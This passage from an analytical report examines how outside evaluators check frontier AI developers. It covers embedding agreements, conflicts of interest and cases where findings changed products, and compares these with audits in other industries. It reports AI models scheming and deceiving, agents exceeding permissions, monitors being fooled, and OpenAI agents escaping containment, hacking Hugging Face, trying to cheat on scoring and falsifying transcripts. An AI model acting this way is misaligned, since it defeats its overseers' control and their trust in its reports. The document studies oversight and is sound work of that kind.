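On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would embed evaluators too. OpenAI published principles for third-party assessments the same month, but the agreements it signed on 16 November are better evidence of what changed in practice. It signed them with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

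Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The 2025 excerpts contained neither protection, so the pilot's terms are better for the evaluator. The terms don't show whether OpenAI still demands written approval from the organisations that test its models just before release.

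One of the new terms bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also keep important information out of Apollo's reports. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was often switched off, and no record of this existed, Apollo might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

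| Arrangement | Access | Can the developer block publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Varies by project | Yes | Anything, by refusing approval | No right stated |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Internal risk report | Yes | Anything | METR stated that there were none |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | No | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Whether they were justified |
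| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Apparently not | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How they limit the conclusions |

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues it falls short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI grants access according to what each evaluation needs instead of treating evaluators like employees. This makes it harder to find unexpected problems. METR can still set its own priorities when it looks for misaligned behaviour, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

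Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. OpenAI's payment is good evidence that the work informs its decisions, but the work isn't much of a check on OpenAI.

### The case against METR as a check

The bluntest critic of the METR arrangement is SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI. A month before Anthropic published the terms, Gyges (2026) said in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not.

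METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from an audit of people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably fail a similar test. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

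METR is also much smaller than the companies it examines. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't come close to meeting the standard described by Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

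Gyges argues that free tokens worth millions of dollars make METR financially dependent even though it refuses cash. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which got the money from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof. This indirect link is the weakest part of the case, because a donor two steps away has little control over what METR writes about Anthropic, though it does show how closely connected the people in AI safety funding are.

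The strongest point is that METR has no authority over Anthropic. It can publish its criticism, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that banking supervisors station inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Amodei seems to recognise the importance of this authority. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and METR's arrangement doesn't require Anthropic to do that.

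Gyges goes further and suggests that the whole plan looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. The argument doesn't depend on this accusation, because even if a sincere company and an honest evaluator signed the same contract, the evaluator would still be small and easy to remove.

Chiodo also worries that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to the Friday drinks will befriend the people they should be criticising. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in the same article. Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The contact that keeps embedded evaluators well informed might therefore also make them too lenient. Rotating them would help, but each newcomer would have to learn how the company works.

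Neither Chiodo nor Edwards trusts the right to redact. Amodei promised that Anthropic would not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Anthropic's redactions in November had a commercial reason, as she predicted, though METR could tell readers about them.

Embedding could also benefit Anthropic even if METR found nothing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. An embedded outside team could reassure investors and weaken the case for regulation.

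### Replies to the critics

METR says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Gyges' best evidence about social ties comes from one of these disclosures. Disclosure lets readers discount METR's conclusions if they think they should, though it doesn't make the ties harmless. Apollo Research has a rule that anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

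A more ambitious reply, made in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that the public shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator's independence. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can judge whether the conclusions follow, and a developer gains less from hiring a friendly evaluator. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie about what it saw, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement.

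I think this is the right answer to much of what Gyges says, but it only works if developers allow it.

 

Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for METR's assessment of its research, so readers still had to rely on METR's judgement.

Evaluators can partly overcome their small numbers by choosing narrow targets. Apollo will examine four claims rather than all of OpenAI, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Six people could plausibly test that claim in four months. But a serious problem might lie outside the four claims. Cotra adds that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and would rather evaluators produced new evidence.

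As for authority, a voluntary arrangement could prepare for a compulsory one by showing what evaluators need to see. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments could help pay for embedded evaluators, get them access and keep them independent. Gyges' objection stands until a government acts on something like this proposal.

### Dependence without cash

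METR refuses fees, which removes one obvious reason to please a developer, but others remain. METR exists to study the most advanced models, and it still depends on the few companies that have them to give it access.

Anthropic says an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team works with Anthropic's permission, in the company's offices and on the company's equipment. On a strict reading, no embedded evaluator could be operationally independent.

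Evaluators' future jobs are harder to regulate. Many of METR's staff could probably get better-paid work at a company they evaluate, and someone who hopes to join Anthropic in two years has a personal reason not to antagonize it. Apollo's rule on financial interests would not obviously cover a job someone only hopes to get. But a ban on moves between evaluators and developers would also exclude people who have worked at a developer and know where its problems are likely to be.

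### Pressure that leaves no document

AI auditors had trouble with disclosure well before anyone embedded them. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in or close to algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended that the law require companies to disclose key parts of audit findings. Most of that work concerned bias and other harms from automated decisions, so it is only a rough guide to frontier models.

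Much of the pressure on an evaluator would never appear in a contract. A developer's engineers might answer questions more slowly after a tense meeting. A manager might mention that the developer hasn't chosen next year's partners. Evaluators might also leave a harsh sentence out of a draft, without being asked, because they expect an argument about it.

Jurkovic and colleagues told readers what changed after Anthropic saw their draft, which is more than most evaluators do. Such a statement can't cover what reviewers chose to leave out of the draft. If an evaluator gave its provisional conclusions to a third party before the developer saw a draft, someone could compare them with the published report and detect some later softening.

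## Documented cases: did outside findings change what developers did?

Developers and evaluators have published enough about some engagements for readers to follow a finding from the test to the developer's response. In these cases, developers repaired products, improved tests and corrected reports after outsiders pointed out problems. We can't say that an outside finding stopped a release in any of them, although Apollo Research once advised against deploying a model, and the developer changed it before release.

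### The first pilots

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes METR describing this work as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". METR wrote that it did not yet have the formal arrangements and guaranteed access it wanted. It therefore had no formal say in either release, and the pilots are poor evidence about whether developers use evaluators' findings.

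According to the same post, METR seemed to have had no special access since then. Its author knew of only one recent case of a developer letting an outside evaluator test a model before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with the British institute, but only with their safety training in place.

When a reader of the post asked an employee of one of the labs about using outside evaluators, the employee replied that outsiders were very slow and that the lab was far better at drawing out its own models' capabilities. This account is second-hand, but these are sensible reasons to ignore an outside test, since a result that arrives late and underestimates the model does little to help the lab make decisions.

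### The gpt-oss recommendations

By 2025, OpenAI was asking outsiders to criticise its methods. SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed its gpt-oss tests, as did METR, whose review is described earlier. In the model card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the reviewers and says that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent and two of the other 10. METR reports that OpenAI fully adopted five of METR's six urgent recommendations and three of its other 11.

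The two counts are hard to reconcile. METR submitted 17 of the 22 recommendations, which leaves five for the other reviewers, but OpenAI's count of urgent items is six higher than METR's. Perhaps two reviewers made the same suggestion and only one called it urgent.

OpenAI seems to have paid attention to what reviewers considered important. But several of the recommendations it adopted were also easy to carry out, such as stating what resources an attacker would have, explaining how experts had performed on the tests, and adding charts. OpenAI was less willing to run more tests. It adopted two of the six that METR proposed, compared with five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's capabilities.

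OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every test to use a stronger set-up that keeps the best of several attempts. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- Another recommendation was to measure how much an open model adds by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.
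- The third was to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, in the criteria for "High" capability, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something that the other tests did not.

The ProtocolQA recommendation mattered most for the release. METR explained that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. The larger gpt-oss model also scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, so without this test OpenAI would have had less evidence that the model was below "High". OpenAI's reason for keeping the test is scientifically respectable, but OpenAI was deciding which tests counted while also wanting to release the model.

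SecureBio also tested gpt-oss directly and found that a version fine-tuned for harmful biology generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison. This was a possible problem because OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would make open models significantly more dangerous even if it stayed below "High". Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, appeared while the work was under way, so SecureBio's comparison was out of date before gpt-oss was released. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the new models itself and concluded that it would not significantly advance the state of the art.

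OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then judged that the model had not reached "High", and the company released it. The reviewers had improved the tests, but nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI would have decided differently without their input. In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI set out to explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions", but the only specific change it described was to the gpt-oss testing method.

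### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic changed the model's training before releasing a later version, and published Apollo's advice in the Claude 4 system card.

If Anthropic's account is right, it would probably have retrained the model rather than release the early version even without Apollo's advice, though the advice may have made the work more urgent. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen. It blamed the problem mainly on the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a company uses to set up a model for its product. Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset containing examples of such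 instructions. It did not think this was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to fix the problem.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It used similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. It also had reasons to doubt how well Apollo's tests represented ordinary use, since most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and some used obviously invented company names. Still, repeating the tests would have been the most direct way to check that the serious problem Apollo had found was gone. Without those results, the public had to rely on Anthropic's own account that it was fixed.

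### Flaws that government testers found

In the clearest case of an outside finding changing a product, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws useless to an attacker because of other safeguards. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique and could take over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's announcement.

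This case is unusual because we have some idea of what OpenAI would have done otherwise. Its engineers thought the flaws were harmless, so they would probably have left them unfixed for a while. Someone else might have demonstrated the attack later, but that person might have been a criminal.

OpenAI publicised the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and NIST credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The company and the agency both benefit from making the partnership look productive, but OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the engineers' initial mistake to impress people.

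The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models without their usual protections. The two sides worked together weekly, so OpenAI could change a safeguard and have the institute attack it again.

The institute had less opportunity to do this with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts found the universal jailbreak mentioned earlier in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity attack. But the institute could not properly test that final configuration. Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. That slightly overstates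 the problem, because OpenAI's campaigns involved outsiders. However, OpenAI organised those campaigns and reported the results.

FAR.AI also tested ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours. It warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated the monitoring might get past all the safeguards. VentureBeat credits red-teaming with a substantial redesign of the product. Other red-teamers took part, so it is hard to tell how much of the redesign was due to FAR.AI.

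### Corrections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR reviewed the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, both before and after Anthropic revised it, so readers can see what changed. Anthropic sent the revised text within a week of receiving METR's draft criticism. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revision allowed METR to drop two significant and six minor objections.

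One significant objection was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. The other was that its argument mainly covered dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although earlier stages of training might also produce such goals. Both objections were about the argument, and METR's list of resolved objections includes no change to the model or its safeguards.

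Some of METR's more demanding recommendations were still unresolved after the revision. METR had recommended expanding monitoring of Claude Code from about 10% of use to nearly all of it. It also wanted Anthropic to investigate whether Claude recognised safety tests and behaved differently in them, and to find a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous capabilities than surveying 16 employees.

That survey was also the main evidence in the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

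The survey also had a more basic problem. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was impossible. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, which would make this a rewritten risk claim, but the correction would not give employees more precise options.

METR's reviews came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. The model had been public for weeks when METR finished the first review, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those uneventful weeks. Ideally, the review would have informed the decision to release the model.

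### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

METR has also tried to assess companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study AI agents they used internally. METR found that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to stop it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

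It also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. In the exercise at Anthropic mentioned earlier, the METR employee disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes, so METR thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

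METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes these findings but does not mention any changes the four companies made because of them. The companies may have made changes privately, but the public evidence is that METR gave a fairly accurate general warning in May and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI had more specific warnings from its own staff and systems, according to its technical report on the incident. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity brought down a service in the research environment. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found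 and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face over the following week, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. Another outside test in June might have attracted more attention, but OpenAI already had evidence that its agents were escaping their restrictions. It lacked a reliable way to get that evidence to someone who would stop the evaluation. This is the problem in Zhang and Esposito's model, where information is worthless to an organisation that cannot act on it.

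Outside testing can create similar risks, as the incident at Irregular showed. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two external testing partners had reported models going beyond the limits of their tests. A full estimate of an evaluation's value would have to subtract the harm it might cause.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

After the break-in, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free model credits.

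The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat on it. The agents had falsified small details in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, which is worrying for a company that relies on transcripts to see what its agents have done.

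OpenAI wrote that the inquiry "informed its own analysis". In the same report, it set out plans to improve containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but did not say which measures, if any, came from the investigators. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so the investigators could not say publicly whether the fixes would work. METR has separately called for longer investigations that would also examine whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes, according to The Decoder.

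Three days after METR published its findings, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already slowed its frontier development to strengthen its safeguards. This is a bigger change than any that followed an ordinary evaluation. METR had given OpenAI private reports earlier in August, so its work may have contributed. But the break-in is enough to explain the change, because it gave OpenAI strong reasons to slow down even without METR.

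The investigators had a clearer effect on the inquiry itself. After they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for this. But METR also admitted that it knew while drafting that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls about the text. It stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

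### The cases side by side

Some evaluations had no visible effect because the result was reassuring. For example, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models.

In the table, "no fee" means that the developer paid no cash. It does not exclude free access or credits.

| Case | Evaluator | Payment | Timing | Finding | Effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
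| gpt-oss test methods, 2025 | METR, SecureBio, Daniel Kang | METR: no fee; others not public | Before release | Weaknesses in the tests | Test method changed | OpenAI, METR |
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research | Not public | During development | Frequent deception; advice not to deploy | Model retrained, but Anthropic already knew of the problem | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Agent security, 2025 | CAISI | US taxpayers | By September 2025 | Two exploitable flaws | Safeguard changed | CyberScoop, NIST |
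| ChatGPT Agent safeguards, 2025 | FAR.AI | Not public | Not clear | Three partial vulnerabilities; heavy reliance on monitoring | Product redesigned after red-teaming; FAR.AI's part unclear | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | METR | No fee | Around release | Low risk | None visible | METR |
| GPT-5.5 safeguards, 2026 | UK AISI | UK taxpayers | Before the final configuration | Universal jailbreak | Safeguard changed; institute could not verify it | Transformer |
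| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | METR | No fee | After release | Weak arguments | Risk claim rewritten | METR |
| Anthropic's automated research report, 2026 | METR | No fee | After release | Weak evidence and a miscounted answer | Correction expected | METR |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR | No fee | Separate from any release | Small rogue deployments plausible | None visible | METR |
| Hugging Face inquiry, 2026 | METR and Redwood | No fee; about $400,000 in credits | After the break-in | Large-scale coordination between agents | Informed OpenAI's analysis; effect on the fixes unknown | OpenAI, METR |

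### Do the clearest changes follow payment?

The public accounts of these cases don't show developers paying the evaluators whose findings they acted on. Taxpayers funded the tests that led to the fixes in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5, and METR took no fee for the reviews that improved OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's reports. Evidently, a developer can take an evaluator's findings seriously without paying it in cash. Some of the other evaluators may have received money, since OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, but the accounts don't show whether they did.

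The ten cases don't show that paid evaluations have less effect. Six of them involve METR, which refuses fees and publishes an unusual amount about its work. A commercial firm such as Irregular can give its customers a useful report that nobody else sees, so even if its findings led to many repairs, outsiders might hear about only a few.

Whether developers acted on a finding seems to depend more on what acting would cost than on who paid for the evaluation. OpenAI could repair two specific flaws in a day, and Anthropic could fix its arguments by editing a document. Monitoring nearly all use of Claude Code or postponing a launch would have cost much more, and in none of the cases documented here did a developer do either because an outsider recommended it. An early version of Claude Opus 4 did need expensive retraining, but Anthropic had its own evidence of that. This roughly fits the earlier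 example, in which a developer that bears only part of the harm makes cheap repairs and refuses expensive ones.

Repairs that take little work are also easier to publicise. A company can announce that it fixed a flaw within a day and look responsible. If it abandoned a model because of an outside finding, there would be no system card to report the decision, and the evaluator's confidentiality agreement might prevent it from telling anyone. So the absence of a documented halt is only weak evidence that none has happened.

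Timing may limit evaluators' influence more than money does. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers complained that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed such problems to the fact that developers grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

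Money still affects what evaluators can test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An evaluator that can't afford this may miss a dangerous capability, and the missed finding would not appear in any list of cases.

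### Do evaluations mainly help the companies?

Some campaigners against developing superintelligence think outside evaluation does more harm than good. Charities and governments give developers expert testing, often for free, and the developers can then advertise their cooperation. The campaigners argue that the results would make the public safer only if the law stopped developers from building or releasing dangerous models. They know of no outside evaluation that has blocked or delayed a dangerous model. They would rather spend the money and talent on campaigning for such a law.

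They also object that evaluation makes outsiders prove a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove it is safe. They argue that a reassuring result can make matters worse by encouraging politicians to wait, even if it shows only that the current model cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

The documented cases support part of this argument. METR's donors paid for work that improved OpenAI's tests, and British taxpayers paid for experts to find a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI is large enough that it could have bought similar help itself. But work that benefits the company can also benefit everyone else. People who used ChatGPT Agent were safer once OpenAI had fixed a flaw that could let attackers take over their agents.

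Defenders of evaluation reply that it makes legislation easier. Lawmakers can hardly require tests that nobody knows how to perform, and opponents of audit bills have often argued that there are no standards or qualified auditors. Each working evaluator weakens that objection. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, and Illinois has passed its audit law. American drug regulation also developed in stages, and Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, decades after it began regulating them.

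This reply explains persuasively how evaluation could lead to stronger rules, but it doesn't show that it will. Politicians could also point to voluntary testing as a reason not to legislate. The Illinois law does not require a developer to hold back a model after an adverse audit, so the campaigners could accept that evaluators helped pass it and still consider it far too weak.

Their point about the burden of proof applies less well to METR's reviews of Anthropic, because Anthropic had to argue that the risk was low and METR judged the argument. METR decided that the argument about automated research was not good enough. If developers had been required to prove safety before release, Anthropic would have had to find better evidence or wait. But the arrangement was voluntary, and Opus 4.6 was already public. METR accepted that the risk was very low partly because nobody had credibly reported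 the model automating a dangerous field of research in the months since its release.

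## What happened in other industries when the inspected party paid

The documented cases of AI evaluations can't show what the same evaluators would have reported if someone else had hired them. Researchers have come closer to finding this out in other industries by comparing inspectors working under different rules or repeating an inspector's measurements. The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

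### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. The High Court introduced the audits after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported them to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

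These safeguards didn't make the audits reliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the required measurements.

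Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected about half of the factories to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory.
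- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

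Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from factory boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% of them above it. Auditors had reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell there. A reading in that band makes a factory look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

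Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the effect is uncertain because it partly reflects a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think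 those readings were genuine.

Nearly all of the reduction from honest audits came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because factories had little reason to fear being caught slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power less than 10% of the time in those cases, compared with over 70% of the time when a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

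Changing the auditors' incentives did not stop factories from avoiding audits. About three in ten submitted no report under either set of rules. Similarly, many New York employers published no audit of their hiring tools.

### Payment, choice and checking

The experiment can't show whether auditors lied because the factories paid them. Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, and Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately. Auditors in the new system also received nearly twice the usual fee, which may have made them more afraid of losing the work.

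The researchers found some evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. However, this only compares reports before and after the change, because the researchers introduced the bonus for all the auditors in the new system at once. They also found tentative evidence that after a back-check at one of an auditor's clients, the auditor became more accurate at factories under the old rules.

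Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been weak alone. If a central fund paid auditors but nobody checked their work, an auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, despite the back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

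Gujarat adopted only some of the package. Since 2015, factories have again paid for their own audits, but software assigns the auditors at random and the fee is fixed. As of 2019, the regulator was reviewing audit reports itself and had not introduced the independent on-site back-checks. 3ie suggests the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The 80% reduction comes from a stricter system than the one Gujarat adopted, so it may overstate what random assignment and a fixed fee can do without back-checks.

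Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar systems, but as of 2019 they still let factories certify their own compliance. National rules from 2025 provide for assigning environmental auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied these tests when they cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages couldn't charge less, one way to attract customers was to pass their cars. Most of these garages also did repairs, so a loyal customer could be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage for the next year's test.

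Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests conducted at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. A garage's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, after controlling for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor was associated with a little over 1% fewer failures.

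Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, and garages in crowded areas might have had higher pass rates for innocent reasons. Three further comparisons make that less likely:

- Some facilities, such as those run by police departments and electricity companies, tested only their own organisation's vehicles. They had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby.
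- Mechanics could cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes before the test, but stricter rules made this harder for cars from model year 2001 onwards. Each competitor was associated with an increase of 0.25 percentage points in the pass rate for older cars and almost none for newer ones.
- New garages responded about four times as strongly to competitors as established ones did. About three-quarters of new garages closed within two years, so they badly needed customers.

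Drivers paid at all the garages open to the public, so this study provides little evidence about who should pay. It does show that a fixed fee is not enough to keep inspectors honest if the customer can go elsewhere next year. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the result has the same limitation.

The difference between older and newer cars also matters for AI, because competition seems to have produced leniency mainly where the test was easy to manipulate. An AI evaluator must make many legitimate choices, such as how long to spend drawing out a dangerous ability and whether to count a partial success. Each choice lets an evaluator that wants to please its client be lenient without breaking a rule.

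In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. If Bennett and colleagues are right, garages were lenient despite this enforcement.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings provide more direct evidence about the effect of who pays, because one agency changed its payer while doing the same job. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment systems.

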